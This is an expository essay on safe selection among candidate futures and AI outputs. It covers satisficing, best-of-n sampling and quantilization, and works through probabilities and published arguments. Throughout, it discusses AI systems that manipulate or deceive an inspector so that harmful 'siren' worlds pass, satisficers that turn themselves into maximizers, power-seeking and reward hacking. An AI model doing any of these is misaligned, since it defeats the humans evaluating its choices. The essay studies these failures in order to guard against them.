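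Suppose that for each of the 99,000 good worlds that pass the bar of 80, there are nine that look just as good but are run by an almost-friendly AI. The chance of a bad pick then rises from 1% to 90%. The average search shortens from 10,000 draws to about 1,000, so the inspectors would see passing worlds more often and might find that encouraging. Raising the bar doesn't help if the almost-friendly AIs' worlds score as well as the good ones.

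How much this objection weakens Armstrong's case depends on the kinds of mistakes AI developers make. Many botched AIs would produce worlds that fail any sensible inspection, and these add nothing to *b*. Others would produce worlds with flaws so slight that most people would still call the result good. The dangerous ones would produce worlds with a serious flaw that the inspection misses, such as a contented population that can no longer change its mind about anything important. Nobody knows how common these worlds would be relative to true successes. But the objection does not require a deceiver or an exotic accident, and it makes the rarity of bad worlds depend on how good people are at building AI, which a safety measure should not have to assume.

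### Random plans that build something dangerous

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in 2022. He imagined an AI that rates plans by how many diamonds they would produce. It then executes a random plan from all those rated above some high threshold, rather than the highest-rated one. Turner worried that many of these plans might still involve building a malign superintelligence.

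He supported it by counting plans. Suppose a plan is a long series of yes-or-no steps, and a method works if certain steps go a particular way, whatever happens in the others. Each step the method leaves free doubles the number of plans that contain it, so a method that fixes 20 fewer steps than another appears in 2^20, or about a million, times as many plans. Turner compared plans that persuade the judge directly with plans that build a superintelligence to do the persuading. If writing the program takes fewer steps than persuading the judge directly, nearly all the plans that win by persuasion will build a superintelligence. Honest plans for producing diamonds would be outnumbered in the same way if they had to spell out what the superintelligence could work out for itself.

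Rob Bensinger makes a more general version of the claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a plan at random, with a probability that depends on its length, and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. Achieving something so difficult usually takes capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Humans are both a resource and a threat, because they are made of usable material and could build a rival AI.

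Turner has since argued that claims of this kind always depend on an assumption about how plans are generated, since an AI that is averse to lying will arrive at different plans from one that hates people. This seems right, so the objection's force against Armstrong's proposal depends on the base distribution. A random draw is likely to be disastrous if that distribution contains every writable plan, but if it contains only courses of action that people might plausibly take, we can infer little about the draw from the step count.

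A higher bar also increases the proportion of passing plans that rely on a superintelligence, because many ordinary human plans could lead to a somewhat better version of the present, but far fewer could lead to a world with no disease or poverty. Armstrong's inspector looks at much more than diamonds and would reject a world in which everybody had visibly died. To pass, the superintelligence would have to hide what it had done or manipulate the inspector, as the paperclip machine does. Turner doubts that any judge could withstand that, and he has broader objections to having one system propose plans for another to grade.

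### When the AI itself is satisfied with "good enough"

In Armstrong's proposal, people apply the bar. Satisficing can also be built into an AI's own goals, so that the AI acts until it expects a good enough result. Armstrong had already criticised that design in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011).

Suppose a satisficing AI is content once it expects to make nine paperclips. It can carry out a complicated strategy itself, or it can rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self. The maximizer will do at least as well on average, because it always takes the decision with the highest expected result and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If rewriting itself is easy, this may be the simplest way to reach the target. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficing AIs are as dangerous as maximizing ones, unless someone finds a very good way to stop them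 from turning themselves into maximizers.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she declines. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she turns herself into a maximizer before the game begins. Another commenter noted that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can commit to a whole strategy in advance, but then she behaves like a maximizer from the start.

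Other readers thought the result came from the definitions. They argued that if satisfaction is part of the AI's goal, so that nine paperclips are worth exactly as much as ten, the AI has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that such an AI is already a maximizer, but one whose utility is capped, and both sides agreed that their remaining disagreement was mostly about terminology. The more practical worry in the thread was that a satisficer might meet its target by building a separate maximizer, which could keep going after the target was met.

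Even an AI that remains a satisficer keeps some of a maximizer's tendencies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that a broad class of decision rules, including a random choice among outcomes that meet a threshold, tends to favour actions that keep options open. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the player can die at once or survive and end with either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer dies in two of the six cases. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 never dies in two cases and dies half the time in the other four. Both therefore have an average chance of death of one in three, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The result concerns goals shuffled at random, which is not how people choose goals, but it shows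 that accepting a good enough outcome instead of the best one need not weaken the tendency to seek survival and power.

Most of this doesn't apply to people who draw worlds at random and stop at the first that passes, because their rule has no target for expected value and can't rewrite itself. It would apply if they told an AI to find them a world that passes. The AI could then use any method that produced a passing world, including designing a siren world, and the estimate *b*/(*a* + *b*) would no longer apply because the draw would not be random.

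People can also abandon the rule on their own. Like Sally, an inspector who has just found an acceptable world may suspect that the next one will be better. In Simon's account, the agent can adjust the aspiration level during the search, for instance by lowering it when no option is good enough. An inspector who instead raised the bar after every success would gradually end up searching for the highest-scoring world.

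### What people give up, and who sets the bar

People who satisfice usually miss the best worlds. With a bar of 80 in the table, a good world that scores 81 is as likely to be chosen as one that scores 98, even if the second really is much better. This loss may not make the choice any safer. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, a bar of 2 gives an expected true value of 1.3 after about 13 draws, and a bar of 4 gives 2.2 after about 430. Someone who could run the longer search but settled for the lower bar would be giving up value for no gain in safety.

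Artinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ordinary decisions. When people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, satisficing usually does worse than optimizing. When they don't, or when the best option is too hard to compute, satisficing can do better than more complex methods. Choosing an entire future surely belongs in the second group, though the decisions in that literature rarely include an option designed to deceive the chooser. After Armstrong came to favour careful modelling of uncertainty, he still told a reader that some pressure against optimizing might be useful.

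Somebody also has to decide how high to set the bar, without most of the evidence they need. People can estimate how many worlds pass, *a* + *b*, by inspecting a sample. They cannot estimate *a* and *b* separately, because the bad worlds that pass are the ones that inspection fails to catch. In the table, bars of 60 and 90 carry the same 10% risk for opposite reasons, so a bar of 60 should be raised and a bar of 90 lowered. The inspector sees only that one world in a thousand passes at 60 and one in a hundred thousand at 90, and cannot tell from either rate whether to raise or lower the bar.

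## Searching fewer futures

People who can't tell what minimum score to require could instead use best-of-*n*, which means drawing *n* worlds at random, scoring them all and taking the highest scorer. This still maximizes within the sample, so they will choose a siren world if the sample contains one. To protect themselves, they keep *n* so small that it probably doesn't.

Armstrong first proposed taking the best of a thousand random worlds. He thought a sample of that size would very probably contain no siren or marketing worlds, but also no good worlds. Finding good worlds would probably take a sample of at least a trillion. The best world in the sample improves as the sample grows, until the sample is large enough to include a siren or marketing world.

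### How large the sample can be

Let *a* again be the fraction of worlds that are acceptable, and *s* the fraction that are siren or marketing worlds. Assume that siren and marketing worlds are bad and outscore every acceptable world. Other bad worlds matter less here than they do for a satisficer, because a bad world with a middling score won't be chosen if the search includes an acceptable world with a higher score.

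One draw misses the acceptable worlds with probability 1 − *a*, so *n* independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. The sample therefore contains at least one acceptable world with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*,

and at least one siren or marketing world with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If *a* is tiny, the probability that the sample contains an acceptable world is close to zero while *n* is far below 1/*a*. It reaches 63% at *n* = 1/*a* and is nearly 100% at *n* = 10/*a*. The probability that the sample contains a siren or marketing world rises in the same way around *n* = 1/*s*. A good sample size is therefore several times 1/*a* but far below 1/*s*.

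Armstrong's example has *a* = 10^−100 and *s* = 10^−120, and he suggested drawing 10^101 or 10^102 worlds.

| Worlds drawn | Chance of no acceptable world | Chance of a siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^99 | 90% | 10^−21 |
| 10^100 | 37% | 10^−20 |
| 10^101 | 0.005% | 10^−19 |
| 10^102 | e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44 | 10^−18 |
| 10^119 | practically zero | 10% |
| 10^120 | practically zero | 63% |

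The window is this wide because he made acceptable worlds 10^20 times as common as siren and marketing worlds. Suppose instead that one world in a million is acceptable and one in ten million is a siren or marketing world. A sample of a million worlds then has a 37% chance of containing no acceptable world and a 10% chance of containing a siren or marketing world. Tripling the sample lowers the first risk to 5% but raises the second to 26%, so no sample size makes both risks small.

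Within the window, it does not matter how seductive the siren worlds are, because however high a world scores, best-of-*n* makes it at most *n* times as likely to win as it was to come up in a single draw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) similarly argues that whether best-of-*n* finds a rare exploit in a language model's outputs depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws.

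### Does a smaller search change the odds?

A commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* doubted that searching fewer worlds would help, because small subsets of the worlds would on average contain the same proportion of acceptable worlds as the whole. Armstrong replied that it mattered whether the sample contained even one acceptable world and even one siren or marketing world, rather than in what proportion, and he gave the example with 10^−100 and 10^−120. The commenter still saw no difference, arguing that the first world found is equally likely to be a siren in a small search or a large one.

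Armstrong then specified that people draw a fixed number of worlds and pick the one that ranks highest. They pick a siren or marketing world if the sample contains one, and otherwise an acceptable world if it contains one of those. The commenter said this clarified the argument a lot, then returned to the separate doubt about whether the highest-scoring worlds really are worse than others.

Searching fewer worlds lowers the risk of choosing a siren if you pick the top scorer, but not if you take the first world that passes a bar. Suppose a million worlds include 1,000 acceptable ones and 10 sirens, and we divide them at random into 1,000 samples of 1,000. The top scorer of the whole million is certainly a siren. But at most 10 of the samples contain a siren, so the top scorer of a random sample is a siren at most 1% of the time. If you take the first world that passes a bar, the chance that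 it is a siren is about 1% whether you search one sample or all million worlds.

### What the extra draws buy

With Armstrong's numbers, first-past-the-post search picks a siren or marketing world about once in 10^20 attempts, while best-of-*n* search over 10^102 worlds picks one about once in 10^18. The second rate is 100 times as high because best-of-*n* search examines all 10^102 worlds, while first-past-the-post search stops after about 10^100 on average.

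More generally, the risk is about *ns* for best-of-*n* and about *s*/*a* for first-past-the-post search. The ratio between them is *na*, the number of acceptable worlds expected in the sample. That number need not be 100, since a sample expected to contain 14 acceptable worlds has only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing none. Its risk is 14 times that of first-past-the-post search.

Another commenter compared choosing *n* to an old puzzle in which someone offers you money to press a button that has a one-in-five-million chance of killing you instantly. In the commenter's version, each press makes the AI simulate another random world, and you can stop at any time and take the best one so far. The commenter thought the right number of presses was usually finite. Armstrong agreed that the best number depends on how common the different kinds of world are and how much people value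 each.

The calculation is short if all acceptable worlds are equally good. Let an acceptable world be worth 1, let rejecting the whole sample and keeping the present be worth 0, and let a siren or marketing world be worth −*H*. Another draw helps if it supplies the first acceptable world, which has a probability of about *a* × e^(−*na*). It hurts if it supplies a siren or marketing world, which has probability *s* and costs 1 + *H*, because the bad world also displaces an acceptable one. These balance at

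*n* = (1/*a*) × ln(*a* / (*s*(1 + *H*))).

With Armstrong's rates and *H* equal to a million, the best sample size is about 3 × 10^101 worlds, which is within the range he suggested. If *H* is as large as 10^20, the best sample size is zero, so people should not search.

If some acceptable worlds are better than others, the extra draws also improve the result. First-past-the-post search picks an acceptable world at random, while taking the best of 10^102 draws picks the highest scorer among about 100 acceptable worlds. If scores within the acceptable group are accurate and normally distributed, the best of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, which may well be worth a risk of one in 10^18.

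The returns from searching more futures diminish quickly, though. The best of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution averages at most √(2 ln *N*), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to selection among AI outputs. Searching 10,000 acceptable worlds instead of 100 raises the average best from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.9, and multiplies the risk of a siren or marketing world by 100.

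### Choosing *n* without knowing the rates

First-past-the-post search stops when it finds a world that qualifies. Users of best-of-*n* must fix the sample size in advance, so they need at least a rough idea of *a* and *s*. A window as wide as Armstrong's leaves room for large errors about *s*. With 10^102 draws, siren and marketing worlds could be 10^16 times as common as he supposed, and the sample would still have only a 1% chance of containing one. But if acceptable worlds were 10,000 times rarer than he supposed, the same sample would have a 99% chance of containing none.

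Nobody knows either rate nearly that accurately. Armstrong's post says that finding good worlds would take at least a trillion draws, and his example in the comments needs about 10^100. He meant both only as illustrations, but they differ by 88 orders of magnitude, and no evidence favors one over the other.

As with a fixed bar, people cannot tell which of the good-looking worlds in a sample are bad. Even if they could, they would learn almost nothing about *s* from a small sample. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, compare two cases that differ only in the true value of the candidates in the top-scoring fraction *δ*. They prove that the expected results of best-of-*n* in the two cases differ by at most

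(highest true value − lowest true value) × (1 − (1 − *δ*)^*n*).

The second factor is the chance that the sample includes a candidate from the top fraction *δ*. If something is wrong with only the top millionth of worlds, it can change the average result of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.1% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. That is reassuring for people who stop at 1,000, unless the worst outcome is so bad that 0.1% of the gap is still a great loss. But good results with 1,000 draws are very weak evidence of what would happen with a million. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite set of candidates can show that a search larger than the set would be safe.

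Trial and error would help if people could repeat the choice. Gui and colleagues prove that if average true value rises with judged rank up to some point and then falls, the expected result of best-of-*n* also has a single peak as *n* grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar theorem for several selection methods. Someone who can check an AI's answers could therefore increase *n* until the results stopped improving, but people choosing the future of the world get only one attempt.

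The upper end of the window may also be less distinct than in Armstrong's example. Perhaps bad worlds do not form a separate class at the top of the ranking and are only harder to judge, so that their scores are lower on average but more spread out. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one. If both sets of scores are normal, with means *μ*₁ for right answers and *μ*₂ for wrong ones and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, this happens at roughly

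*n* = exp((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / (2(*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)²)).

If good worlds score 2 points higher on average than bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1, the number of draws before the highest-scoring bad world catches up with the highest-scoring good one depends on the standard deviation for bad worlds. It takes about 5 × 10^21 draws if that standard deviation is 1.2, about 3,000 if it is 1.5, and about 7 if it is 2. An inspector would have to know which worlds were bad to measure it.

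All these calculations, like the estimate for first-past-the-post search, hold only if the futures are drawn at random, so a sample of ten gives no protection if an AI designed all ten.

### Twenty-five decisions

Armstrong also suggested searching only "realistic" worlds, which people can list rather than sample at random. Suppose humanity faces 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect its future. These might be which of 25 very different AIs to turn on and release together, or more ordinary choices, such as which stocks to buy and which charities to support. Each of the 2^25 = 33,554,432 combinations of answers leads to a world. People inspect those worlds and choose the best-looking one.

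He expected such a short list to contain no marketing worlds. He also thought it was far more likely to contain an acceptable world than 33 million random worlds were, because the worlds on the list follow from decisions that people consider important.

The size of the list explains why it is unlikely to contain a marketing world, but not why it would contain a good one. If one world in a trillion were acceptable, 33.5 million random worlds would have a 0.003% chance of including one, and at a rate of 10^−100 the chance would be about 3 × 10^−93. The good worlds come from the human preferences already built into the options, because people discard countless pointless or horrible courses of action before they write down 25 worth considering. The commenter who had suggested that Armstrong was weighting worlds by plausibility later noticed that this proposal does so openly.

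The list also doesn't stay short for long. Each further decision doubles it, and 400 decisions would produce more than 10^120 worlds.

Restricting the list also has a drawback, since people can get nothing better than the best combination on it. The commenter with the button argued that if siren worlds are rare enough, an open-ended random search might be worth the risk even when the 25 decisions are known to offer a highly livable world.

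Armstrong called it absolutely crucial that none of the 25 AIs optimize for the judge's approval. The worlds on the list are not independent draws, because each AI runs in half of them, or about 16.8 million. If one AI did optimize for approval, the fraction of marketing worlds could jump from almost nothing to about one half, and the top scorer would almost certainly be one of them. Shortening the list would not help, because with only three decisions that AI would still run in four of the eight worlds.

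An option can break the proviso without being an AI. Buying shares does so in the case of the company that goes on to build a paperclip maximizer. The commenter who described that case added that a decision could lead to such a machine through a complicated chain of everyday events that no human could foresee. On that view, even inspecting the consequences of which shoelace to lace first could be lethal. However, this would require an extraordinarily accurate prediction. The machine influences the inspector through details in the predicted world, such as the text on its billboards, and a forecast too rough to reproduce that text would not convey the message.

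## Quantilization: a random choice from the top fraction

To set a bar or a sample size well, people need some idea of how common bad worlds are, and when they inspect entire futures they have almost none. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how far selection can multiply the harm hidden among the candidates, no matter which candidates contain it. Taylor proposed it as a rule for AI agents choosing actions while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI whose only task is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. People can use the same rule to choose among worlds.

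### From many candidates to one world

A *q*-quantilizer needs a base distribution, a judged score for each world and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. Write γ(*w*) for the probability that a single draw from the base distribution produces world *w*. The rule has three steps:

1. Rank all the worlds in the base distribution by judged score.
2. Go down from the top, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches *q*.
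3. Pick one of the worlds counted so far at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Each world in the top fraction then has probability γ(*w*)/*q*, and every other world has probability zero. If the last world counted would take the total past *q*, it gets only the remaining probability.

With 1,000 equally likely worlds and *q* = 0.01, the rule picks one of the ten best-looking worlds, each with a probability of one in ten. With *q* = 1, it picks from all 1,000, so how good a world looks has no effect on the choice. With *q* = 0.001, it always picks the best-looking world, which makes it a maximizer limited to worlds the base distribution could have produced.

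Nobody could rank every possible world, but people can approximate the rule with a sample. They might draw 10,000 worlds, keep the 100 with the highest scores and pick one of those at random. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, a short introduction to the idea, describes another method, for language models, which uses a sample to estimate the cutoff score for the top fraction and then draws new answers until one scores above it.

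### Why hidden costs rise at most 1/*q* times

Let *c*(*w*) be a cost that the judged score leaves out, such as the amount by which a world is worse than doing nothing. It may be zero but never negative, and nobody needs to know which worlds have it. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability that the quantilizer picks *w*. By construction,

*p*(*w*) ≤ γ(*w*)/*q*.

Multiplying both sides by *c*(*w*) keeps the inequality, because the cost is not negative:

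*p*(*w*)*c*(*w*) ≤ γ(*w*)*c*(*w*)/*q*.

Adding this up over all worlds shows that the expected cost of the quantilizer's choice is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of a random draw from the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

Suppose there are a million equally likely worlds, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. The ten highest-scoring worlds are sirens that each cause 1,000 units of harm, and the other worlds cause none.

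| *q* | Worlds in the draw | Average judged score | Chance of a siren | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 95 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 99.995 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | almost 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

The expected cost reaches the limit in every row because all the harmful worlds rank at the top. If they scored no better than the rest, selection would not raise the expected cost.

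*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. In the table, power and danger do increase together, but at different rates. The first tenfold selection adds 45 points to the average score and 0.009 percentage points to the chance of a siren. Going from *q* = 0.01 to *q* = 0.0001 adds only half a point to the score but almost ten percentage points to the chance of a siren. Where scores have an upper limit, most of the benefit comes early, while the possible harm keeps growing in proportion to 1/*q*.

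The limit also holds when people approximate a quantilizer by sampling. Suppose they draw *m* worlds from γ and pick one at random from the best *r*. World *w* turns up *m*γ(*w*) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/*r* chance of being picked, so the chance of picking *w* is at most (*m*/*r*) × γ(*w*). With *m* = 10,000 and *r* = 100, the factor *m*/*r* is 100, the same as for an exact 0.01-quantilizer. With *r* = 1, the procedure is best-of-*m* sampling, and the factor is *m*.

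The same reasoning limits the chance of any particular event, if the event is assigned a cost of 1. MIRI uses this to answer the objection that an AI that settles for a good enough result might build a maximizer. Building one may be an excellent way to satisfice, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do it if it is rare under the base distribution. If a random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of building a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

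### The highest score within that limit

For any non-negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of a random draw. Taylor proved that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected judged score.

The guarantee has to hold for every possible cost, including one that is 1 in a single world *w* and 0 everywhere else. A random draw then has an expected cost of γ(*w*), and the rule's expected cost is its probability of choosing *w*. Since *w* could be any world, the rule must choose each world *w* with a probability of no more than γ(*w*)/*q*.

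The rule has a total probability of 1 to distribute, and no world can receive more than its cap. The expected score is highest if the top-scoring world gets its full cap, then the next, and so on until the probability runs out. Any other distribution leaves some world below its cap while a lower-scoring world has some probability, and moving probability from the lower-scoring world to the higher-scoring one would raise the expected score. The caps of the worlds in the top fraction *q* add up to exactly 1, so the best distribution gives each of those worlds its full cap and all other worlds zero, which is what the quantilizer does.

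Best-of-10, for instance, also keeps every world within ten times its base probability. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, its winner averages 90.9, compared with 95 for a 0.1-quantilizer, because best-of-10 sometimes draws ten mediocre worlds. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, but notes that best-of-*n* is optimal by other criteria. The commenter thinks people might as well quantilize if they can easily specify a safe baseline but know only that the cost is never negative.

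The theorem also explains why the rule has to be random. A rule that always takes the same world, even an unremarkable one at the 99th percentile, raises that world's probability from γ(*w*) to 1. Among a million equally likely worlds, this multiplies the expected harm from any flaw hidden there by a million, where a 0.01-quantilizer would multiply it by 100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that rules which maximize a weighted sum of score and typicality have the same weakness, because they also choose a single option. If the options form a continuous range, each with a base probability of zero, the possible harm has no limit.

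### Errors in the worst places

Taylor's second justification starts from errors in the scores. Let *g*(*w*) be the judged score of a world and *f*(*w*) its true value, with doing nothing worth 0. Suppose people know that the inspector's error, |*g*(*w*) − *f*(*w*)|, averages at most *k* over the base distribution, but don't know where the errors are. To be safe, they assume that an adversary who knows their rule places the errors to make the result as bad as possible.

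The adversary gains nothing by making a world better than it looks, and so spends the whole allowance on making worlds worse than they look. Because *k* is an average, a large error in a rare world uses up little of it. In a world with base probability γ(*w*), the score can exceed the true value by as much as *k*/γ(*w*). If the rule picks that world with probability *p*(*w*), people lose *k* × *p*(*w*)/γ(*w*) on average, so the adversary does most damage in the world whose probability the rule has multiplied most. For a quantilizer that factor is 1/*q*, and the guaranteed value is

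(average judged score in the top fraction *q*) − *k*/*q*.

Any other rule with the same largest factor loses just as much to the adversary, and by the previous theorem, its average score before that loss is no higher. So some quantilizer always gives the best guarantee. If even that guarantee is below 0, people should reject all the worlds and do nothing.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the top fraction *q* has an average score of 100 − 50*q*, and the guarantee is highest at *q* = √(*k*/50).

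| Average error *k* | Best *q* | Average judged score | Worst expected loss, *k*/*q* | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The less people trust the scores, the larger the top fraction they should choose from. If the average error is above 50, no quantilizer is guaranteed to beat doing nothing. Even with an average error of only 0.5, a maximizer choosing among a million equally likely worlds could pick one whose true value is 500,000 points below its score.

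Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, argues that people should set *q* from evidence about how accurate their scores are, because they don't know the hidden cost or how much of it would be too much. They could get this evidence by checking the scores on a fresh set of ordinary cases. That seems better than guessing, but such a check can easily miss rare, enormous errors. If the inspector overrates one world in a million by ten million points, that adds 10 to the average error, yet a check of 10,000 worlds has a 99% chance of missing every such world.

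The scores must also be more than accurate on average, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. If the inspector overrates the best-looking tenth of the worlds by 900 points each and underrates the rest by 100 each, the errors average zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer always chooses a world 900 points worse than it looks.

Carey extends Taylor's theorems to errors that can cancel in this way. If no world can be more than *c* better than it looks, the guarantee shrinks by a further (1/*q* − 1) × *c*, or 900 in this example. If worlds can be better or worse than they look by any amount, only a plain draw from the base distribution guarantees anything. If they can be better by any amount but worse only up to a known limit, the best guarantee is at one end of the range of *q*, either a plain draw or maximizing.

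### Why the sirens stay in the draw

Siren worlds rank at the very top, which seems like a reason to exclude the top from the draw. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggested choosing between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Another replied that in most cases where the top is bad, the band below it will also contain bad options.

Under Taylor's assumption, the suggestion only lowers the guaranteed value, because the adversary can put the errors in whatever band people use. With evenly spread scores and an average error of 0.5, the top tenth guarantees an average value of 95 − 5 = 90, while the band between 85 and 95 guarantees 90 − 5 = 85.

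People who know more about the errors can do better. In the example with ten sirens among a million worlds, suppose they know that every siren ranks in the top 1,000. They can then pick at random from the worlds ranked 1,001 to 10,000. This excludes all the sirens, lowers the average score from 99.5 to 99.45, and raises the factor for the remaining worlds only from 100 to 111.

Gillen describes a different assumption about error under which cutting off the top can give the best guarantee. People give each world an estimate and a probability distribution for its true value, which is wider where they are less sure. They also know that the true values do not surprise them much on average over the base distribution, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability density they gave to the true value. If two worlds are equally likely, an error of ten points uses up less of the adversary's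 allowance in the one people were less sure about, because a low true value there would surprise them less, whereas under Taylor's assumption it uses up the same amount in both. The adversary therefore concentrates on the uncertain worlds. If uncertainty grows fast enough towards the top of the ranking, the best rule leaves out the top and picks at random from the worlds below it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses a simpler method with a similar effect to choose among language-model answers. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Like the maximizer that corrects its scores, it can therefore choose a familiar answer over a strange one with a higher original score.

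However, the dangerous part of the ranking is not always the top. The *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, gives an example in which the errors come from three sources with different averages, and expected true value rises and falls several times along the ranking. Cutting off only the top in that case would leave a bad stretch in the middle.

In other cases, such as when errors are independent and normally distributed, cutting off the top discards the best candidates. Gui and colleagues compared scores with correctness for language-model answers in 65 combinations of a scoring model and a task. The top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the average answer in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. This gives some support to keeping the top by default, although nobody in those tests designed answers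 to fool the scorer.

### A share of the candidates or a minimum score

If the base distribution stays the same, choosing *q* amounts to choosing a minimum score. The *AISC team report* redefines the quantilizer as a procedure that finds the score reached by a fraction *q* of the base distribution, then draws at random from everything that scores at least that high. In the earlier example of a billion worlds, 100,000 score at least 80, so choosing randomly among them is quantilization with *q* = 1/10,000. One in a million of all the worlds is a siren or marketing world, so the 1/*q* bound allows at most a 1% chance of picking one, the same chance calculated earlier.

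The two rules respond differently when the candidates change. Suppose that in a new set of a billion worlds only 1,000 reach 80. People with a fixed bar keep looking until they find one of them, which makes each passing world a million times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/10,000 accepts lower scores and keeps this factor at 10,000. If the candidates improve so that half of them reach 80, the factor for the fixed bar drops to 2, while the quantilizer still chooses from the top ten-thousandth and its factor stays at 10,000. A fixed bar is then more cautious, and people who quantilize should consider a larger *q*.

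A third possibility is to choose at random among the worlds whose scores come within, say, 10% of the highest. The cutoff then depends on the highest score rather than on a score or share of worlds fixed in advance, so one extreme world can defeat the method. If a siren world scores 1,000 and nothing else scores above 100, only the siren world qualifies.

A quantilizer always returns a candidate, even if all the worlds are poor, so its users need the option of rejecting its choice and doing nothing. A search with a fixed bar may instead go on for a very long time, but its users can still apply Taylor's bound by tracking how often worlds pass. If one world in 10,000 passes, the expected hidden harm of the chosen world is at most 10,000 times that of a random draw. The pass rate does not show how many of the passing worlds are bad.

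## What the quantilization guarantee depends on

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of its base distribution, so the value of the guarantee depends on how harmful the base distribution is. If one in twenty candidate worlds is a hidden catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance of selecting one reaches 100% at *q* = 0.05, and the guarantee rules out nothing at that value or below.

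*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody has checked any particular apple. But trusting the pick requires a reason to believe that the heap is mostly sound, and the overview lists where such trusted distributions come from as one of the problems quantilization leaves open.

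### Where the candidate worlds come from

Drawing random descriptions of worlds would make the limit useless, because nearly all of those worlds would be lifeless. The odds of drawing each world would also depend on the language of the descriptions, because a world with more descriptions comes up more often.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem for AI agents that learn from a numerical reward. One state of the environment gives a falsely high reward, and the agent can reach and leave it in many ways. Nearly all of the agent's highest-scoring plans therefore lead to that state, so choosing among them at random usually changes only the route. Everitt and colleagues design a random choice in which different plans must earn their rewards in different states, but they consider it too demanding to run in practice.

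Plausible continuations of the present make a better base distribution, though they include any dangers the present already contains. Suppose 5% of them end in catastrophe. An inspector will reject most of these on sight, so the guarantee only has to cover the ones that look attractive. If one catastrophe in 10,000 looks attractive, five continuations in a million are attractive catastrophes, and a 0.01-quantilizer picks one at most 0.05% of the time. However, nobody can measure the one-in-10,000 rate, because it is the rate at which inspection fails.

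Human proposals would rarely contain deliberate horrors, but people can write only a limited number of them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers generating more with a language model, prompted to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. That prompt also fits someone who merely believes they are good. As *q* shrinks, the selected texts come from increasingly unlikely characters, one of which might be a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and kindly biologist. A commenter replied that the trade-off between filtering and safety probably matters less than the chance that the training data was already unsafe.

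Prompting is also a form of selection. If a text has a one-in-a-million chance of opening with a particular prompt, conditioning on that prompt can make some continuations a million times as likely before the quantilizer ranks anything.

A very accurate model of human behaviour has the opposite problem. It may predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. One suggestion is to vary the imagined circumstances, such as the order in which the person reads the options or the temperature of the room. This is harmless for most decisions, but not for one such as whether to take a jacket, which should depend on the temperature.

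Even small errors in such a model can undo the protection. Suppose trusted people would never press a certain button, and a model trained on their behaviour gives pressing it a probability of one in a million. The imitation is excellent by ordinary standards. But if pressing the button scores highest, a quantilizer with *q* at one in a million will press it every time, while staying within its limit relative to the model.

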